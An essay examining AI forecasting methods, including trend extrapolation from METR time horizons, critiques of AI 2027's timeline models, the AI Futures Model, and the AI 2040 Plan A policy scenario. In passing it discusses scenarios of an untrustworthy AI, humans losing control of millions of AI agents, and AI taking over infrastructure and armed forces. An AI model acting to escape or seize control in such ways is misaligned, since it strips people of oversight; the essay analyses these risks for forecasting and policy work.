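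Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series*, compared direct and iterated forecasts of 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, especially when the model could use data from many past months, and their advantage grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

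This is encouraging for step-by-step forecasting, but it supports scenario writers much less than it might seem to. The economists derived their monthly rule from hundreds of past months. No comparable record exists of companies handing their research over to AI, so a scenario writer has to base the rule for that step on judgement and analogy. The economists also applied the same equation every time, whereas a scenario adds new actors and new kinds of event. Finally, an error in the starting figure matters less each month in the unemployment example, because the excess shrinks, but an error about today's speed of AI research would grow if AI speeds up that research.

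Trend extrapolation is also iterative. Someone who doubles a horizon of 12 hours to 24, then 48, then 96 is applying one simple rule repeatedly. Someone making a direct forecast would instead compare pairs of leading models released a year apart to see how much longer the later one's horizon was. Trend extrapolation and incremental conditional forecasting therefore both proceed in steps, but they differ in how much the forecaster allows each step to change the next.

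### Feedback and breaks in the trend

Extending the straight line on METR's chart assumes that whatever drove progress in the past will keep driving it at the same rate. The slope already reflects increases in AI companies' spending and research staff, which grew throughout the period. But the forecast will be wrong if something new starts to matter, such as AI that does a large share of the research, or if an old input such as money stops growing.

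*AI 2027* included this feedback from the start, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the scenario got the direction right, if not the details. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's much higher estimate is correct, the people who worked through the consequences of AI research assistants did better than those who expected recent trends to continue.

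An extrapolator can respond to a break in the trend once it appears in the data, but this takes time. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was less than half of the central estimate. With that much noise, progress at twice the usual four-month doubling rate would have to continue for about five months before a single measurement could rule out the old trend. Companies also keep their newest models to themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's estimate in its Haiku 5.5 documentation was 1.7 times the earlier rate, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. Zvi adds that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

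The apparent break in the trend may be partly an illusion. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, so a return to the normal pace would look like acceleration. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check. But it thought the true effect could be larger than its estimate if companies automate more of their research.

Thinking about feedback doesn't guarantee a better answer either. The scenario's forecast of the research speed-up received its worst grade for 2025, but by November 2026 it looked too cautious. A forecaster who had abandoned it after the first grading would have missed what came next. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several imperfect indicators at once, and looking for sudden changes as well as extending trends. They note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so a forecaster who relies on a single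 chart may lose it just when spotting a break matters most.

### What happened to the forecasts for 2025

Neither method has a long record in AI, but a survey by AI Digest provides one year's results. It asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict where various measures would stand at the end of the year. Most of those who had worked or studied in AI had done so for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

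| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
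| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents forecast the benchmarks best. They were almost exactly right about two but overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, where several reasoned that companies would train their models specifically to do well on it. *AI 2027* overestimated it by more. It expected 85% by the middle of 2025, which was still above the best score in December.

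The survey respondents were much further off on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey itself, whose starting figure for OpenAI was already several months old. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They multiplied by two or three, in line with earlier growth, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the correct starting total of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. *AI 2027* came much closer with its revenue forecast, though it was published some months later and could draw on newer figures.

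A forecast based on a plausible scenario can be less accurate than one that extends the existing trend, as happened with Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Some of the people who explained their forecasts expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because those would attract scrutiny, but the companies published them. Others did not extend the trend and said only that the benchmark was hard. The few respondents who predicted that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem also relied on a plausible scenario that proved wrong. They expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public within the year.

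The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and it did. Another question, about persuasion, cannot be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

These results suggest that a benchmark score is easier to predict a year ahead than how much people will pay for AI or what they will think of it. They don't compare the two methods directly, because the respondents could reason however they liked and most gave no explanation.

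Trend forecasts of capabilities can still be badly wrong. Researchers created a set of tests called Think Fast and used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast AI's 50% horizon, the length of problem it can solve half the time, when it doesn't first write out its reasoning. In their median forecast, this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably already manages 15 to 40 minutes. Its true horizon is hard to estimate precisely because it solved nearly every problem in the tests.

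### Older studies of technology forecasts

Forecasters have to look outside AI for a longer record. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked which old predictions about many technologies had come true. Of nine features examined, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. However, experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

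Mullins (2012), in *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting*, reached a similar conclusion in a related project. Quantitative trend analysis had the highest success rate. Forecasts from games and scenarios did somewhat better than guessing, but not by enough to rule out chance.

This is the most direct evidence against using scenarios as predictions, and it should lower a reader's confidence in the dates of *AI 2027*. But part of the difference may come from the questions, because people tend to use trends for subjects with good data and scenarios for subjects without any. Forecasting that computers will double in speed is easier than forecasting how an army will use them, whatever the method. The scenarios in such collections also served many purposes, and some may never have been meant as best guesses. The difference between "whether" and "when" fits the 2021 scenario quite well.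 Kokotajlo got the order of the main technical changes right by judgement, and said he had been lucky with the years.

### The model behind AI 2027's dates

Scenario writers usually use both methods. The timelines supplement to *AI 2027* used two models to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon to a level that the authors thought sufficient, allowing for AI speeding up research along the way. The other started from the date when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks, then added estimates of how long it would take to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work.

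The blogger titotal (2025) published the main criticism of these models in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He objected most strongly to the curve. The authors thought it quite likely that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially, and represented this by making each doubling take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take

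4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This happens wherever it starts. From 12 hours, the curve reaches 2,000 hours in about 22 months. If the best AI could do only 42-second tasks, about a thousandth as long, the curve would still get there in about 34 months, just a year later. With a constant four-month doubling time, the same handicap would cost 40 months. The shape of the curve had therefore largely fixed the answer before the data came in, and titotal thought the authors had given too little reason for choosing it.

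He also complained that the model's assumptions about how much AI was already speeding up research gave implausible results for past years. He further objected that a graph the team had shared widely did not come from the model it was supposed to illustrate.

Lifland agreed with several of the criticisms. He corrected the errors and changed the model, which moved its dates somewhat later. But he defended the idea that growth could be faster than exponential. An AI that can do anything a person can, for as long as a person can, has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite. An exponential never becomes infinite, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point if such an AI ever arrives. Going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one minute to two.

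This is a good argument that the curve will bend, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure. Both would be hard to check on METR's chart after only a year. Starting from 12 hours, the straight line would reach 96 and the bending curve about 127, and the interval for Opus 4.6 was far wider than the gap between them. After three years, the two forecasts would be completely different.

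### The AI Futures Model

The team replaced both models in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. It still begins with METR's time horizon and a guess about the horizon an AI needs to take over all of a company's coding. But to project the date, it now calculates the pace of research instead of extending a line by a fixed rule. The pace depends on the company's computing power, its human and AI coders, and how well its researchers and AI systems choose experiments. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner, while improvements become harder to find.

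The forecaster does not know the right value for most of these quantities, so the model uses Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each quantity, such as the growth rate of computing power, from a range the forecaster considers plausible. It then calculates a path one short period at a time, starting each period from the results of the last. It records when AI takes over coding on that path, then repeats the process with new values. After many runs, the model's probability that AI will take over coding by a given date is the share of paths on which it does so by then.

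Running a simulation model many times is close to incremental conditional forecasting without the prose. It avoids the main weakness of a single path, because one run can have a tenfold speed-up and the next none at all. But it does so only for the quantities included in the model. A wrong equation will be wrong in every run, so adding runs reduces the noise in the result without correcting the model's assumptions.

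When it appeared, the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from how the team modelled the period before full automation, when AI helps researchers but cannot replace them. AI sped up research a great deal during this period in the old model, and much less in the new one. Suppose that eight years of work remain at the present pace. The work takes four years if AI doubles the average pace, but almost seven if AI makes it only 1.2 times as fast. The delay reflected the team's change of method much more than anything that had happened in the world.

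The forecasts have moved uncomfortably far for a quantitative method, and they have moved back since. The team sharply revised its forecasts in November 2026 because of METR's evidence on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. An outsider who disagrees can at least find the assumption and change it. METR (2026) notes in its February progress report that one of its researchers had already published a simpler version of the model, which forecasts when AI will have taken over nearly all AI research.

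These simulations include no elections, leaked memos or thefts. A forecaster who expects a frightened government to restrict data centres has to work out, outside the model, when it would act and how strict the limits would be, then enter the result as slower growth in computing power. The model can then calculate how many months of delay the restriction would cause.

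## Can the method test a policy, and does publishing a scenario change the outcome?

To test a policy, the writer assumes a government adopts it, then works forward to see whether it still helps a few years later. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone has missed an obvious move. The AI Futures Project calls this scenario scrutiny. If the writer can't come up with a believable story in which the policy solves the hard problems, the team treats that as a serious warning about the policy.

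Some proposals are too vague to start a scenario from. Somebody who calls for the democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence may have nothing to write down, because they have not decided which countries would take part or how they would settle disputes. Other proposals don't specify what happens after their goal is reached. The writer Gwern asks people who want America to build such a system before China what America would then do with its one-year lead. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China a licence, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

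A policy can also work as intended and miss the main danger. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI in autumn 2027 that it may not be able to trust, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Suppose Congress had made developers liable for the harm their systems cause. OpenBrain might have released fewer risky products, but the law would not help it choose between losing control of its AI and losing its lead. The team accepts that liability could work well in a story about criminals misusing AI. For a small policy like this, the team suggests finding a future in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that future is and how much the writer had to change the main story to reach it.

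### Retraining displaced workers

Most of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed supported retraining. The usual argument for it is that earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created others, so governments should help people move from the old jobs to the new ones.

To test this, suppose that AI can do all office work by January 2030 (all dates here are invented). An accountant loses her job and begins a two-year course to become an electrician. She qualifies in January 2032, along with many other former office workers, so electricians' wages are already falling. Meanwhile, the AI systems that replaced her have been doing research on robots, and the companies that rent out those systems want to sell manual labour too. Her two years of study get her one year of work if robots can wire a house by January 2033, or thirteen years if they can't do so until January 2045.

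Some customers will always prefer a human, but whoever writes the scenario has to specify how many jobs that preference supports. The team thinks that working through these steps shows retraining to be a bad answer to AI that can do everything people can. The example supports only the narrower conclusion that the value of retraining depends on how long AI still can't do manual work after it has taken over office work. The historical argument gives no reason to ask about that gap. Retraining could do a lot of good in the slow and moderate futures of the economists' survey.

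### The pause that needed an earlier step

The team's own plan also had a problem, because its draft had the United States and China agree to a pause that neither could verify and that each would gain by secretly breaking.

Suppose that secret progress is worth 10 units to a country that gets away with it, and that being caught costs 30. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating pays when

10 × (1 − p) > 30 × p

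which is true whenever p is below 25%. Without better ways to detect hidden AI development, p would probably have been low and the treaty would not have lasted. The crash programme that the team added, an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", would raise p.

The team says finding this problem also changed its priorities outside the story. Research on verification has to begin well before anyone wants to sign a treaty, whether the treaty comes in 2028 or 2035. This is the best example of the method improving a policy, although it rests on the team's account of its own draft.

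### What passing the test is worth

A believable story in which a policy works shows that it could work, but is little evidence of how likely that is. Séb Krier, a critic who once worked for the British government, argues that designing a scenario to favour a chosen outcome is not very hard. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the Plan A team replies that it is very hard, because they kept finding that ideas they liked contradicted other parts of the plan.

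Both can be right, because contradictions do remove some plans, but a writer who wants a policy to succeed can keep redrafting until it does. A harder test is to give the draft to someone who wants it to fail. The AI Futures Project suggests that this person ask what happens if making AI safe is much harder than the writer expects, if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator, or if progress is slow enough for China to build its own supply of chips. The team also says that a policy should work in many futures besides the one its author wrote down, so scenario scrutiny still needs to be paired with something like the British government's set of contrasting scenarios.

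### AI 2040: Plan A as a conditional forecast

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the most ambitious attempt at scenario scrutiny, on 9 July 2026. It recommends a policy and predicts what would follow from it. The authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they intend the effects it describes as forecasts of what would happen if governments did. They estimate P(effects | Plan A) and leave P(Plan A) aside.

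The plan centres on a deal in which the United States, China and other countries make AI research public and slow it down together. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should reveal everything except the weights of their models. The table is based on a summary by the Japanese technology site ITmedia.

| Period | What governments do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China agree to pause new models but keep using existing ones | AI does not fully automate its own research in 2030, as it otherwise would have |
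| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that oversees AI | More companies and countries gain access to advanced AI |
| 2030–2035 | They hold AI at the level of top human experts | AI does about 85% of all work, and economic growth reaches about 100% a year |
| 2035–2039 | They keep the limit in place | Researchers learn to train honest AI and to check that it is honest |
| From 2040 | They relax the limits | AI becomes superintelligent and takes over infrastructure and armed forces |

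Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in its scenario, while everybody else behaves naturally, even if that means trying to thwart America. So the authors assume American policy but predict China's decision to sign.

The economic predictions are extreme. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. ITmedia reports a government dividend of about $1 million a year for each American by 2035. For some 340 million people, that comes to $340 trillion a year, more than ten times current US GDP. The median economist in Karger's survey expected growth of 3.5% a year even with rapid AI progress.

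The authors compare Plan A with four other plans, labelled B, C, D and S, meant to cover the main ways America could respond or fail to respond. Plan S is a complete shutdown. According to Zvi's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the authors reject it because they think such an agreement would be unstable unless AI kept advancing and people received some of the gains. They object that under the plans without a long delay, developers would have at most a few months to try out safety methods before handing control to their AI systems.

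That reasoning makes the growth forecast more important than Zvi suggests when he agrees with another commentator that slower economic effects would hardly change the recommendations. The dividend helps keep voters behind the deal, and there would be no money for it at ordinary growth rates.

The team has also put rough numbers on failure. A commenter who spoke for the authors under Zvi's post put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously decay before 2040 at about 50%. Over the eleven years from 2029, that amounts to a yearly risk of

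1 − 0.5^(1/11) ≈ 6%

In the story the deal holds. A reader who sees only the story will think the plan much safer than its authors do.

### Objections to the premise, and the authors' answers

Plan A forecasts that AI companies will build superintelligence within one to ten years. Many critics reject the idea that it is coming soon. Zvi, who broadly shares the forecast, says that anyone who disagrees with it should oppose the plan, and that the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Neither side can prove its case, so adopting the plan would mean acting on a disputed forecast, with serious consequences if it is wrong.

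The authors have since moved even further from these critics. Plan A's deal comes two years after the date they forecast in November for a superhuman AI researcher. Anyone who accepts the newer forecast has to bring the deal forward, which leaves much less time for the verification research it depends on.

Another reader doubted that governments could hold AI at the level of top experts for a decade. The commenter speaking for the authors replied that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and gave it roughly a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. But this reply didn't address the reader's worry about the AI systems themselves, which was that people would lose control of millions of brilliant agents under any rules.

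The deal between America and China has drawn the most detailed criticism. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to research and time to catch up, which are the terms America is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to China like containment. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* doubts that China will see a need for any deal, since it trails by perhaps eight months in AI and leads in batteries, robots and electricity. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, America would have more reason to want an agreement, because the side that is falling behind gains most from one. That is a fair point about motives, but it does not show which terms both sides would accept at the same time.

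The same critic noticed that the plan does not say how the countries would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, they ban a training method if a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The arrangement is backed by "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning that either power could destroy the other's AI computing capacity but would lose its own. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. A dangerous AI would give no such signal, and the experts judging it would probably disagree. The author answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that even this loose arrangement would be better than none, and that they would welcome a better one.

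In the pause example, a treaty held if the chance of detection and the penalty were both high enough. Plan A does a lot to raise both. The critic objects that governments also need to know what counts as a violation, which Plan A leaves open.

Krier worries most about state power. Plan A lets governments inspect the traffic in data centres, and it allows only 100,000 H100 equivalents for consumer services that keep no record of what people ask, compared with 100 million for services with partial privacy protection and 100 billion for those with none. If the world used all three allowances, fully private use would be about a millionth of the total. The authors reply that the American government can already look inside data centres, and that their system would let the public and other countries see what the government sees. One of them added that Plan A would still work with many more private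 services. A commenter objected that officials now need a reason to demand particular records, whereas Plan A would give them direct access.

Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A before its release, made the criticism most relevant to the method. He calls the problem "selective optimism" because readers cannot tell which events the authors recommend, which they predict, and which they only hope for. In the table above, for example, it is unclear whether the consortium makes wise decisions because such bodies usually would or because the plan depends on it. This makes the forecast hard to use, since readers do not know what it is conditional on. The team says it wishes it had done better here and points to a supplement that lists its assumptions.

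A reader of the launch post complained that the scenarios left out a possible move, which is the kind of omission the team looks for in other people's plans. If Americans came to fear AI companies as much as they do in the story, a presidential candidate could promise to take over the companies, and the law might already allow it.

### How a published scenario can change events

Publishing a scenario may change the outcome, because the people it describes can read it and respond. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. They suggest that forecasts of fast progress may attract money and talent and so speed up progress, while pessimistic forecasts may slow it down.

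Their example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. The American semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its plans, and companies believed they would fall behind if they failed to keep up. Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The example shows that an industry can organise itself around a forecast, but not that this has happened with any AI scenario.

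The fear about *AI 2027* is that a story about a race will encourage one. Whether it could depends on how the race works. Suppose two countries would each gain 10 if both held back, a country that holds back alone gets nothing, and a country that races gets 6 whatever the other does. If q is the probability that the other side will hold back, then holding back is better when

10 × q > 6

or when q is above 60%. A government that puts q at 70% will hold back. If a vivid story persuades it that the figure is 50%, it will race, although nothing about the technology has changed. But if racing paid 12, the government would race at every value of q and the story would make no difference.

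*AI 2027* describes a situation closer to the second case, in which each side already has strong reasons to race. Ngo also challenged the race framing in Plan A, because he expected other disruptions. According to Zvi, Larsen replied that people already think and talk this way, especially in Washington, and that a scenario has to acknowledge it. That is a good reason to describe the race, but a story can still strengthen a belief its readers already hold. By the same arithmetic, a believable account of a deal that holds could raise q. Plan A seems intended to do this, since it says that something good can happen if enough people advocate it.

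### What the scenarios have demonstrably done

The evidence for real effects is thin. Rodriguez and Cox report that *AI 2027*'s readers included Vance, but this doesn't show whether he or anyone else in government acted differently as a result. One commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* makes two plausible guesses. The first is that politicians' staff read the scenarios and that the authors are more likely to be asked for advice because of them. The second is that if Kokotajlo had not written *AI 2027*, Senator Bernie Sanders would have been less likely to interview him.

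The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came within weeks of Plan A's release, but the timing alone doesn't show that the scenario influenced them. The attack on Hugging Face is enough to explain OpenAI's pause. Showing that a scenario mattered would require a decision-maker's account of what they would have done without it, or documents from the time that cite it.

### What this does to grading

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 60% chance, and her warning leads people to take precautions that reduce the chance to 30%. If the disaster does not happen, a grader may call her an alarmist, even though 60% may have been the right probability without her warning. A forecast that helps cause the outcome it predicts will get a better grade than it deserves.

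A grader can't observe what would have happened if a scenario had not been published. But some predictions are harder for readers to influence than others. A scenario is unlikely to have much effect on next year's chip production or a benchmark score, so a grader can score those predictions as usual. Graders should be more careful with predictions about treaties, pauses and public alarm, especially after a scenario has become famous.

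The forecaster can help by stating the exception in advance, as in the November forecast, which was conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. The exception has to be precise, because if a two-week pause at one company counts as slowing down, almost any missed date can be excused. The forecaster could specify, for example, that the forecast no longer applies if the leading companies halve the growth of their training compute for at least six months.

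Plan A is hard to test for a different reason. It says that events will obviously never happen exactly as it describes. If America and China sign no such deal, nobody can check whether growth would have reached 100% a year under it. The forecast for a world without the deal is easier to test, because it says that AI will have fully automated AI research in 2030.
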